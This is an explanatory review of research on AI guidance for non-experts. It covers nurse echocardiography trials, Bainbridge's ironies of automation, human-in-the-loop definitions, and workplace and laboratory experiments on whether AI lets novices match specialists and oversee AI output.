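# AI guidance for non-experts, expert oversight, and what a "human in the loop" can mean in practice

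## What do guidance, expert oversight and a human in the loop mean?

AI guidance means an AI system telling a person what to do next as they carry out a task. It lets people attempt work that normally takes years of training. One example is echocardiography, or ultrasound scanning of the heart. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave eight nurses with no ultrasound experience half a day of training and up to nine practice patients each. Each nurse then scanned 30 people, in Bordeaux or New York. As the nurse moved the probe, a program called HeartFocus analysed the live picture. An oval on the screen showed where the probe was, and an arrow showed where it should be. Once the picture was good enough for diagnosis, the nurse held still and the program recorded it. Five cardiologists later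 read the recordings and judged every nurse's exam clear enough for the trial's four main questions about the heart.

### The four jobs of an expert

A cardiologist who scans her own patient does four jobs at once. She carries out the task by finding the right spot on the chest and the right tilt of the probe. She checks the result, including whether the view is correct and whether the chamber looks small because it is small or because the probe has slipped. She handles unusual cases, such as a heart in an odd place or a finding nobody asked about. And she is accountable for the outcome to the patient, the hospital and perhaps a court.

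Hospitals already divide these jobs to some extent, since trained sonographers usually scan and cardiologists interpret. In the trial, the nurses did the scanning and little else. The program and the cardiologists shared the checking, with the program grading the picture continuously. The trial excluded people with a known chest deformity or a missing lung, so the nurses didn't see some unusual cases, although 169 of the 240 patients did have a known heart abnormality. An expert also scanned every patient, so nobody depended on a nurse's scan alone.

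Guidance can take over the skilled part of scanning without taking over the other jobs, because they require different knowledge. A nurse needs a steady hand and a view of the screen to follow the arrow, but to check the picture she needs her own idea of what a correct one looks like. If she trusts an image only because the program recorded it, her agreement adds nothing to the program's grade, and she will not catch a mistaken grade. Unusual cases require still more knowledge, because the arrow points towards a standard view and someone has to know when that view will miss the problem. It is hardly fair to make a person answer for the outcome unless they have the knowledge and the authority to refuse the program's advice.

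After a year of scanning, a guided nurse may well recognise a bad picture, and software may come to grade pictures better than either nurses or sonographers do. But these abilities are separate from scanning, and a trial of scanning does not establish them.

### What counts as guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, created a legal class for this kind of software in February 2020 at the request of the company Caption Health. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025) defines such software as a device that connects to the scanner, analyses the scanner's output and gives the operator feedback for improving the image.

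A written checklist does none of that. It is the same for every patient, and the person using it must work out which line applies and whether the last step succeeded. Guidance software makes those judgements for her. This may let a beginner do more than she could with any checklist, but it also gives her fewer chances to judge for herself.

AI can also do the task itself. Caption has a separate program that measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. According to the FDA papers on that program, its users are responsible for image quality and diagnosis, and a licensed physician must operate it or supervise its use. The program produces the measurement, so the person's role is to check it and take responsibility for it.

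The FDA's rules for guidance software require less of the operator. The label must warn that only qualified medical professionals may interpret the images. The only operator error in the FDA's table of risks is failing to follow the guidance. The table does not list following wrong guidance as an operator error. That is reasonable as long as someone qualified looks at every image afterwards, but it would be a serious gap if nobody did.

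### In, on and out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act; and to machine learning, where people supply training data. In the machine-learning sense, the human may be an annotator who labels the examples that are hardest for a model. The annotator's work shapes the model but does not block any particular output, so it is not oversight of the model in use.

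For the other senses, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer the clearest test, which is whether an AI output can take effect without human action. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after the person has acted on it, whereas with a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer gives the human a limited time to veto" at adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux point out that the human's role changes in kind between the two. If the person falls asleep, a system that needs approval stops, while one that allows a veto carries on.

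Out of the loop means that nobody can step in before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux imagine a car that combines all three arrangements. It changes lanes only if the driver confirms each change (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react (out of the loop). Someone may have adjusted the braking thresholds beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a form of on-the-loop control exercised in advance.

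These terms describe a person's position, not what that person is able to do. By Baum and Laux's test, the guided nurse and the cardiologist are both in the loop, because the nurse is needed to produce the image and the cardiologist is needed to read it and make the diagnosis. A hospital could replace the cardiologist with a program, keep the nurse, and still truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

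Expert oversight is a stronger idea. It means that someone who could do the work unaided checks it, handles unusual cases and stops errors. Baum and Laux likewise don't count someone as an overseer merely for clicking "approve" on every decision. They also place the overseer outside the process, arguing that a person whose action the process needs is part of what must be overseen. They accept that one person may have to be both participant and overseer, but in that case they want a second, independent overseer at another level of the organisation. Much of the evidence on oversight concerns reviewers, who must accept, change or reject an AI output and who may or may not be experts.

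Whether the reviewer is an expert matters a great deal, according to *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024). The paper classifies situations by the skill of the user and the skill of the model. Experts using a strong model can supervise it or choose to let it run. When non-experts use a strong model, supervision is generally a problem because they may not know enough to tell acceptable advice from bad advice. The paper presents a design framework rather than an experiment.

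### Tacit knowledge and automation bias

The cardiologist and the nurse differ partly in tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person cannot fully put into words. Trost and colleagues mention the shape of the chest, the position of the ribs and the patient's breathing, which make each heart scan a little different. An expert adjusts to all of these but may be unable to explain how.

Software may still outperform experts who have such knowledge. According to Chignell and colleagues, experts' predictions vary more than a model's, partly because mood, illness or forgetfulness makes experts inconsistent, and partly because they draw on accurate implicit knowledge, for example about rare cases. The model will beat the expert if inconsistency accounts for most of the variation, but not if implicit knowledge does. Since experts cannot spell out what they know, one has to compare their decisions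 with what happened to the patients to find out which it is.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. In anchoring, a related bias, people agree with an AI system more readily because they saw its answer before forming their own. In the strict sense, automation bias requires that the person had the contrary evidence and could interpret it. A nurse who follows a wrong arrow because she cannot recognise that the picture is wrong lacks the knowledge to notice the error, so this definition does not cover her case, and reminding her to stay alert will not give her that knowledge.

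### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand, rather than remove, the problems with its human operators. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Her five-page paper is an argument based on earlier studies, with no new experiment.

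The designer thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose with a human in mind. The operator must also watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. He may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a failing plant or from his own misjudged action. Something unusual has probably happened when he takes over, so he needs more skill than average.

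Knowledge declines without use, as manual skill does. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time.

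Bainbridge thought that monitoring an automated system was a worse task for the operator than taking over from it. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a log is little help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the operator must check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations fast enough, and if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear on what grounds the operator can accept or reject them.

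Escalation, which means passing a case to someone more expert, does not solve this problem, because the supervisor loses the same skills if she never practises them. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. She also recommended training in general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so they may need the greatest investment in training. She did not oppose automation, and cited a cockpit-simulator study in which control was better with an autopilot.

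Unlike Bainbridge's once-skilled, now idle operator, the guided nurse is busy and has no old skill to lose. But Bainbridge also considered computers that advise a person who then acts, and this part of the paper fits AI guidance closely. Someone who follows advice reacts more slowly than someone who can work out what to do, and gets no practice in thinking about the process. Written procedures have a similar weakness because they cannot cover every possibility. An organisation that trains people to follow instructions still relies on them to think in situations the instructions don't cover.

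### Deskilling and the out-of-the-loop problem

Deskilling has two senses. Bainbridge used the older one, in which an employer redesigns a job so that it needs less skill, for example by reducing a controller's work to monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues use the newer one, in which a person loses a skill through disuse. The first can happen without the second. A hospital that hands scanning to AI-guided nurses deskills the job immediately, but its sonographers lose their ability only if they stop scanning. The nurses face a separate risk, failure to acquire skill, in which a learner never gains a skill because the AI did the work that would have been practice.

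The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been watching a system do worse when they have to step in, as Bainbridge's operator does. The causes are faded skill and a loss of situation awareness, or understanding of what is happening and what it implies. The name is misleading, because someone who is formally in the loop can have the problem too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes how a user of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to office work, where generative AI moves people from producing content to verifying it. Mitchell and colleagues go furthest, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so the claim depends on how well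 those studies support it.

Studies of AI guidance need to test whether a guided non-expert can do the work and whether she can also oversee it. A fair test of the first compares her results with an expert's while the AI is switched on. A test of oversight has to include cases where the AI is wrong, because good results with the AI on may only mean that the AI was right. It should measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. It should also measure the wrongful override rate, which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would miss no errors. Her unaided performance, which is how well she does with the AI switched off, shows how much of the skill is her own.

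## Can AI guidance let an untrained person do skilled hands-on work?

The best evidence comes from heart ultrasound, where nurses with a few hours of training have used AI guidance to take images that cardiologists could use. Results from other hands-on work are more mixed. A headset seems to have helped beginners complete a fabrication process on their first attempt, while chatbots gave little measurable help to beginners in a biology laboratory.

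### How the software steers the probe

An ultrasound probe shows one slice of the heart at a time. A cardiologist needs several standard slices, called views, and the operator finds each one by slightly changing the probe's position, angle and pressure. Beginners usually need a teacher beside them to learn this.

Guidance software takes over part of the teacher's job. It recognises structures in the live image, estimates how far the current view is from the target and gives the operator a movement to make. It repeats this after each movement. Caption Guidance, the program for which the FDA created its legal class, also shows a live meter of image quality and records automatically once the image is good enough for diagnosis.

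HeartFocus does the same with its oval and arrow, and it has two fallbacks for when a good enough view never appears. In "best-effort" mode, the nurse can save the best clip from the scan so far. In manual mode, she chooses what to record.

All of this depends on the program grading the picture correctly. Huh and Park (2026), in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, reviewed 31 studies of ultrasound guidance and training. They want researchers to report how confident a program must be before it prompts or records, because that threshold affects how much users over-rely on the program.

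### The nurse trials

Narang and colleagues (2021) ran the trial that supported Caption Guidance's authorisation. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and then scanned 240 patients at two American hospitals, aiming for ten views of each heart. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports that a blinded panel of experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The figure was the same for the ventricle's function and for fluid around the heart. It was 92.5% for the size of the right ventricle, 83.3% for the structure of the tricuspid valve and 57.5% for the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that brings blood from the lower body to the heart.

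Trost and colleagues later used much the same design for HeartFocus. Five cardiologists graded the exams without knowing whether a guided nurse or an unguided expert had done each one. Both groups scored 100% on the trial's four main questions. The vena cava was again the weak point, with 78.3% of the nurses' exams good enough to judge its size, against 98.3% of the experts'.

The nurses also produced usable clips less often than the experts. Depending on the view, they succeeded in 77.5% to 97.5% of attempts, while the experts succeeded in at least 98.3% for every view. The nurses' exams could still score 100% on the main questions, presumably because several views show the same chamber and a cardiologist can manage without one of them.

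The nurses did well from their first ten patients onwards, so practice during the trial apparently contributed little to their results. They averaged 23.6 minutes per patient. Trost and colleagues did not time the experts but expected them to be faster.

No nurses scanned without the program, so the trial cannot show how much of the result came from the guidance. With 240 patients but only eight nurses, it also reveals much less about how nurses differ than about how patients differ. The nurses were beginners at ultrasound, but all had at least two years of medical training and were used to handling patients. DESKi, which makes HeartFocus, funded the trial and employed four of its authors.

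The results depended heavily on how each clip was recorded. The program recorded 67.4% of the clips automatically, and 99.7% of those were good enough for diagnosis. Another 21.3% were best-effort recordings, and 93.9% of those were good enough. The nurses recorded the remaining 11.3% manually, and only 40.5% of those were good enough. By these figures, about 160 of the roughly 195 unusable clips were manual recordings.

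Manual recording relied on the nurse's own eye more than any other part of the trial, and it went wrong more often than not. This does not prove that the nurses judged badly. They probably turned to manual recording when the program had already failed to find a good view, and they may have knowingly saved poor clips.

### What an adequate picture leaves out

In both trials, experts judged whether images were good enough to answer a short list of questions. Neither trial established whether the answers were right or whether the scan helped the patient. Elnaeem points out that Narang and colleagues' endpoint was not diagnostic accuracy, time to diagnosis or patient outcome. Trost and colleagues also leave the question of patient benefit to future research.

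Trost and colleagues did compare the cardiologists' heart measurements from the nurses' images with those from the experts' images. The two sets correlated strongly, with coefficients above 0.60. Correlation alone is a weak test of agreement, because it would be just as high if every chamber looked 10% too small on the nurses' images.

A set of good images can also be incomplete. Huh and Park warn that a lung scan can give false reassurance if it skips part of the chest. They found studies that tested guidance for scanning the lungs, the urinary system, the abdominal aorta and trauma patients, but most relied on experts' ratings of the images and few tracked patient outcomes.

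Conditions outside a trial may also be harder. Trost and colleagues did not recruit from intensive care or emergency departments, and they tested the program with one handheld probe. Kumar and Blaivas (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* that image models trained on one manufacturer's large machines often perform several percentage points worse on handheld devices or on another manufacturer's images. A hospital that changes its probes therefore cannot assume the trial results still apply.

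### A study in which only experienced users gained

Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, tested AI guidance for heart ultrasound on young doctors and medical students. Fourteen were beginners, who received a ten-minute lecture and ten minutes of hands-on teaching. The other ten were more experienced doctors, who had spent two to three years in a training programme that included ultrasound. Each participant looked for a standard view of all four heart chambers on three people without known heart disease, with and without AI assistance, in random order. The AI labelled structures, graded the picture and suggested movements.

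AI guidance made no clear difference to the quality of the beginners' recordings. All the essential structures were visible in 57% of recordings made with AI and 59% of those made without it. The slice through the heart was correct in 26% with AI and 17% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The beginners also took longer with AI, a median of 136 seconds compared with 75 without it.

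The experienced doctors got the correct slice in 60% of recordings with AI and 37% without it. They showed all the essential structures in 87% with AI and 67% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Lenning and colleagues suspect that the beginners lacked the hand skills to use the advice. Someone who has not learned how a small tilt changes the picture will struggle to follow an instruction to tilt. They also suspect that the live grade encouraged people to keep searching for a better picture, which would explain the extra time.

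The gap between these beginners and the HeartFocus nurses is large. Lenning and colleagues equate a picture showing all the essential structures with a score of at least 3 out of 5 on a standard quality scale, the same score Trost and colleagues required for a usable clip. For the same four-chamber view, the nurses reached that standard in 96.2% of patients. The nurses had more training and practice, and their program recorded automatically, whereas Lenning's participants had to tell the investigator when they had found their best view.

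Other studies suggest that the amount of training matters. In one cited by Lenning and colleagues, operators trained for about ten minutes, and only about 63% of their guided scans were good enough to assess the left ventricle's function, though the patients had acute brain injuries and may have been harder to scan. In another study, beginners practised for two weeks with the same make of device that Lenning's team used. They took better pictures than a control group on a later test without AI, but they had also practised more. Lenning's study was small and could have missed a modest benefit for beginners, so it is better evidence that guidance can fail after 20 minutes of teaching than that it fails for beginners in general.

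### A headset that follows the work

Ultrasound guidance helps with one picture at a time. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents APEX, a system built for longer procedures. The researchers tested it in a Harvard cleanroom, a laboratory for making microscopic devices. Users wear mixed-reality goggles that film their view and overlay instructions on it.

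The researchers first record experts performing the procedure and match the recordings to its written steps. One AI agent prepares a plan from those steps. While the beginner works, a second agent describes the equipment, materials and actions in each video frame. A third identifies her current step, using a memory of what she has already done. A fourth compares her actions with the plan, warns her of mistakes and tells her what to do next.

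In one example, a user set an etching machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds, and the system warned that the step required 50 watts for 30 seconds. Lin and colleagues tested four kinds of mistake on this machine, including opening the chamber too early, and report an average detection accuracy of 96%.

With APEX, beginners completed the etching process about as well as a typical experienced user in a single session. Beginners who had only the equipment manual often failed to finish. In another task, beginners spread a thin film over a silicon wafer by spinning the wafer. Those with APEX got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt, while those without it failed to make a continuous film or missed the target by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues measured the thickness at three points on each wafer, so this result did not depend on an expert's opinion.

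Lin and colleagues do not state how many beginners took part. The sample sizes they give are for video frames and points on a wafer. The demonstration is promising, but without the number of beginners, it gives little idea of how often others would succeed. Five of the paper's authors work for UltraReality Technology, which helped develop the goggles' software. Lin and colleagues say that APEX transfers expertise to beginners, but they report no test of the beginners without the goggles.

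Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) argue in *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, that accurate components do not guarantee a useful system. A correct instruction can arrive too late, and a program that misreads one moment may carry the error into its later advice. By that standard, the film thickness obtained with APEX is better evidence of its usefulness than its 96% detection accuracy, because it shows what a person achieved with the whole system.

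### Chatbots in a biology laboratory

The largest randomised trial of AI help for beginners in a laboratory had a less encouraging result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use leading chatbots and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks without human instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial focused mainly on three of the tasks, which formed a core sequence.

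Four of the 77 participants with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). There had been reasons to expect a large effect. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed had predicted that 27% of participants with chatbots would complete the sequence, against 12% of those without.

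Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that chatbot access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a moderate harm to more than a doubling of the success rate, although they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

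There were other signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people completed the step in the chatbot group than in the internet group. On one task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The chatbots seem to have helped people more with starting tasks than with finishing them.

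Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Even experienced scientists may find AI less useful for laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

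In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots had also often given incorrect advice. They found that 2026 models were more accurate, so today's chatbots may help beginners more. But they tested the advice without giving it to new participants, and o3's results had already shown that good answers do not always lead to success in the laboratory. No randomised laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published.

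### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the system can see, when it corrects the person, and who decides that a step has succeeded.

| Study | Can the system see the work? | Does it correct the person as they work? | Who decides that a step has succeeded? | Result for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Yes, continuously | Yes | The program, when it records automatically | 98.8% of scans adequate for left-ventricular size |
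| Trost and colleagues | Yes, continuously | Yes | The program for most clips, the nurse for 11.3% | All exams adequate for the four main questions |
| Lenning and colleagues | Yes, continuously | Yes | The person, with the program's grade to help | No clear improvement |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, through the goggles | Yes | The program, by tracking each step | Matched an experienced user; number of beginners not stated |
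| Hong and colleagues | Only if the person uploads a picture | Only if the person asks | The person, until a later laboratory test | No significant difference in completing the core sequence |

A chatbot usually has only the user's description to work with. A beginner may not realise that she has handled something wrongly, so she may not mention it. A camera or an ultrasound picture can reveal the mistake anyway. But the trial offers no direct support for this explanation. Of the people with chatbots, 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed on the one task that Hong and colleagues analysed. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because occasional photographs show less than continuous video, and people may have uploaded more when they were already in trouble.

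Immediate correction matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. Lin and colleagues note that many experiments fail because of brief slips that nobody can repair or reconstruct later. An operator who misplaces an ultrasound probe loses a few seconds and can see the effect of each new movement. In a procedure that lasts days, a beginner may discover a mistake long after making it and have to guess which action was wrong.

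But seeing the work and correcting it were not enough in Lenning and colleagues' study, where beginners had a live grade and suggested movements yet gained nothing measurable. HeartFocus could also test the picture against a fixed standard and record it at the right moment, so the nurse didn't have to decide when to record. Given how poor the manual recordings were, this and the nurses' extra practice may each explain much of its success. Lenning's experienced doctors improved with guidance even though they had to decide when to stop, so experience may partly make up for the lack of automatic recording.

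An automatic test is more useful the more closely it measures the result that matters. Film thickness is close to what a device maker wants to know, but picture quality is a less direct measure of what a patient needs, which is a correct diagnosis. For many steps in a biology laboratory, a program monitoring the bench may have nothing to measure until much later.

The comparison groups also differed. Lin and colleagues' unassisted beginners had a manual, while Hong and colleagues' had the internet, including videos of people doing similar work. APEX might have shown a smaller advantage over beginners who had such videos. The tasks ranged from a few minutes for a heart view to weeks for the core laboratory sequence. A fairer test would give beginners the same task and randomly assign them to a text chatbot, a system that watches them work, or one that also checks each step.

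None of these studies deliberately gave people wrong guidance to see whether they would notice it. The chatbot trial came closest, because the chatbots gave wrong advice without being set up to do so. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect answer or to ask the right follow-up question. People with chatbots submitted their first requests for laboratory materials sooner than people without them, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

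## Can AI guidance let a non-specialist do a specialist's desk work?

Desk work produces something that someone can read and grade, such as an article, a program or a set of answers. With AI, non-specialists have matched or nearly matched specialists on some of these tasks. They fell short mostly when they had to judge and improve the AI's output. In one experiment, people who had used AI did no better than those who had not when both groups were later tested without it.

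### Analysts, marketers and technologists at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at IG, a British financial trading company that publishes articles about investing on its website. The experiment tested whether people in one occupation could use generative AI to do the core work of another. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts whose job includes writing the articles, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The marketers worked in a related field but did not normally write articles, and the technologists' work had nothing to do with writing them.

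Each participant first outlined an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants an AI tool built for IG, while the rest worked without it. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
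|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, the three groups' outlines were statistically indistinguishable. The marketers' articles also scored very close to the analysts', but the technologists' articles scored about half a point lower. The technologists' writing grades averaged about 3.4 with or without AI.

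AI did save time. Across all participants, an outline took an average of 23 minutes with AI and 63 without, and an article took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. If the technologists' times were typical, AI let them produce an article of their usual quality in about a quarter of the time. That could be useful, although it would not let them replace the analysts.

The groups were small. If the researchers split the 12 analysts evenly, only six used AI, so the near-tie between analysts and marketers could hide a real difference in either direction. Charter, a publication about the workplace, also cautions that the experiment covered one specific set of marketing tasks.

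### What the technologists did with the drafts

Bojinov and the study's other researchers interviewed participants to find out why the technologists had fallen behind. In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report that technologists treated the article as technical documentation, which should be short and direct. Some cut marketing language because they didn't recognise its purpose, shortened the text below the best length for search engines, and deleted lines that invited the reader to take a next step. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing.

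According to Harvard Business Review, many technologists instead pasted the AI's suggestions into their articles because they did not know how to adjust them. Bojinov told Charter that people working in a field they don't understand are "just performing at the baseline of the model". At IG, some probably did this by pasting in drafts unchanged, while others probably made the drafts worse by editing them badly. Grades for unedited AI drafts would help to show how much harm the editing did.

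In either case, the technologists were fully in the loop, with complete control over the text but a poor idea of what a good article looked like.

Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results through "knowledge distance", or how far one occupation's knowledge is from another's. Rand compares it to learning a second instrument, where a woodwind player will find another woodwind easier than a violin. The "GenAI wall" is the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders. That point depends on the task as well as the distance, which is why the technologists reached it when writing but not when outlining. An outline follows a template, and even a beginner can judge whether a suggested heading is reasonable. An article requires many small decisions about tone, emphasis and audience, and Candelon and Bojinov think these depend on tacit knowledge.

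This explanation fits the results, but it rests on only three occupations. Marketers and technologists also differ in other ways. For instance, marketers may write more in their ordinary work or care more about how an article reads. Testing more occupations at a wider range of distances would help separate these explanations.

A much larger experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble found a similar levelling at the ideas stage. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) gave 776 professionals real product-development problems, to work on alone or with a colleague, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced balanced proposals. However, a product proposal is closer to IG's outlines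 than to its finished articles, so the experiment does not show whether AI would also have helped people do the other department's work.

System administrators, who keep an organisation's computers running, describe a similar limit in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026). They found that AI made more advanced tasks accessible, but one estimated that it completed only "60 to 70%" of a task and said the remaining adjustments still required expertise.

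### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested what people could do with AI and what they could do after losing it. In spring 2024, they recruited consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to attempt data-science problems outside their normal work. The AI group received short training in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. The control group received training in Google and the websites programmers commonly consult. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the problems without AI.

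Each consultant received two of three tasks at random, each meant to take 90 minutes. One was to clean and analyse two datasets in Python. Another tested statistical understanding. The third was to predict the results of international football matches and judge whether the predictions were reliable enough to base investments on. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would give a wrong answer if left to work alone.

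The main sample was the 487 consultants who finished both of their tasks. On the coding task, consultants without AI scored an average of 63 percentage points below the data scientists. Those with AI scored 14 points below, a difference that could be due to chance. AI reduced the gap from 32 points to 12 on the statistics task and by about two-fifths on the prediction task, but consultants with AI were still clearly behind the data scientists on both.

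The coding score was the percentage of correct steps, so a program could score well and still give its user a wrong answer. A fully correct answer required ten correct steps. Only five of the 167 consultants in the AI group who submitted the task managed this, and nobody without AI did.

Previous experience mattered, as it had for the marketers at IG. With AI, consultants who were already comfortable with coding came within five points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics. Those with the least coding experience gained the most from AI on these tasks, but they had started much further behind. On prediction, even the experienced coders with AI were still 20 points behind the data scientists.

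The statistics task came closest to testing oversight, because it asked consultants to check recommendations that an AI might make and to decide how to respond when a model performed badly. But they could use ChatGPT while doing this, so their scores do not measure how well they could check the recommendations on their own.

Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. The AI group did no better than the control group, so its members showed no sign of keeping the skill they had seemed to have. Most had little or no coding ability to begin with, so they had failed to gain skill rather than lost it. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which supports the body only while it is worn. The experiment was short, though, and the consultants were doing difficult tasks under time pressure. The result shows that completing a task with AI is poor evidence of learning,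 but it does not rule out learning from AI over months or with proper teaching.

Wiles and colleagues also found that the consultants who had used ChatGPT became overconfident in it and were worse than the control group at predicting which kinds of problem it could solve. This is a particular concern for non-specialists, who may be unable to recognise a wrong answer and so have to rely on knowing when the tool is likely to be wrong. BCG employed several of the authors and OpenAI employed one, but this finding is unfavourable to ChatGPT.

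### Biology questions that models answered better alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading language models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer-based tasks.

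The novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of questions. Their overall accuracy was a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for the others. In the exception, the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper they most needed, which may have removed much of the advantage of having a model to find information.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a virology test, for example, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The results therefore do not show which group would do better with the same tools and time.

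The models often scored even higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On another set of biology questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices clearly got useful help from the models, but not all the help the models could have given.

Choosing between answers may have been part of the trouble. The novices had several models to consult, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. Most (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, but novices who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Someone who doesn't know the subject may reject a right answer because it looks odd, or choose a wrong one because it sounds more convincing. Final scores cannot show how often either happened, or how often a novice failed to ask for the information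 that mattered.

The largest exception was a set of very hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that working back and forth with a model can help on more open-ended tasks. But a few participants had found the questions posted online, so the team stopped collecting data on that set early. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the novices added something of their own.

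Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When novices said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it scored about 35%. The AI users judged their own answers better, but a supervisor still could not have relied on their certainty.

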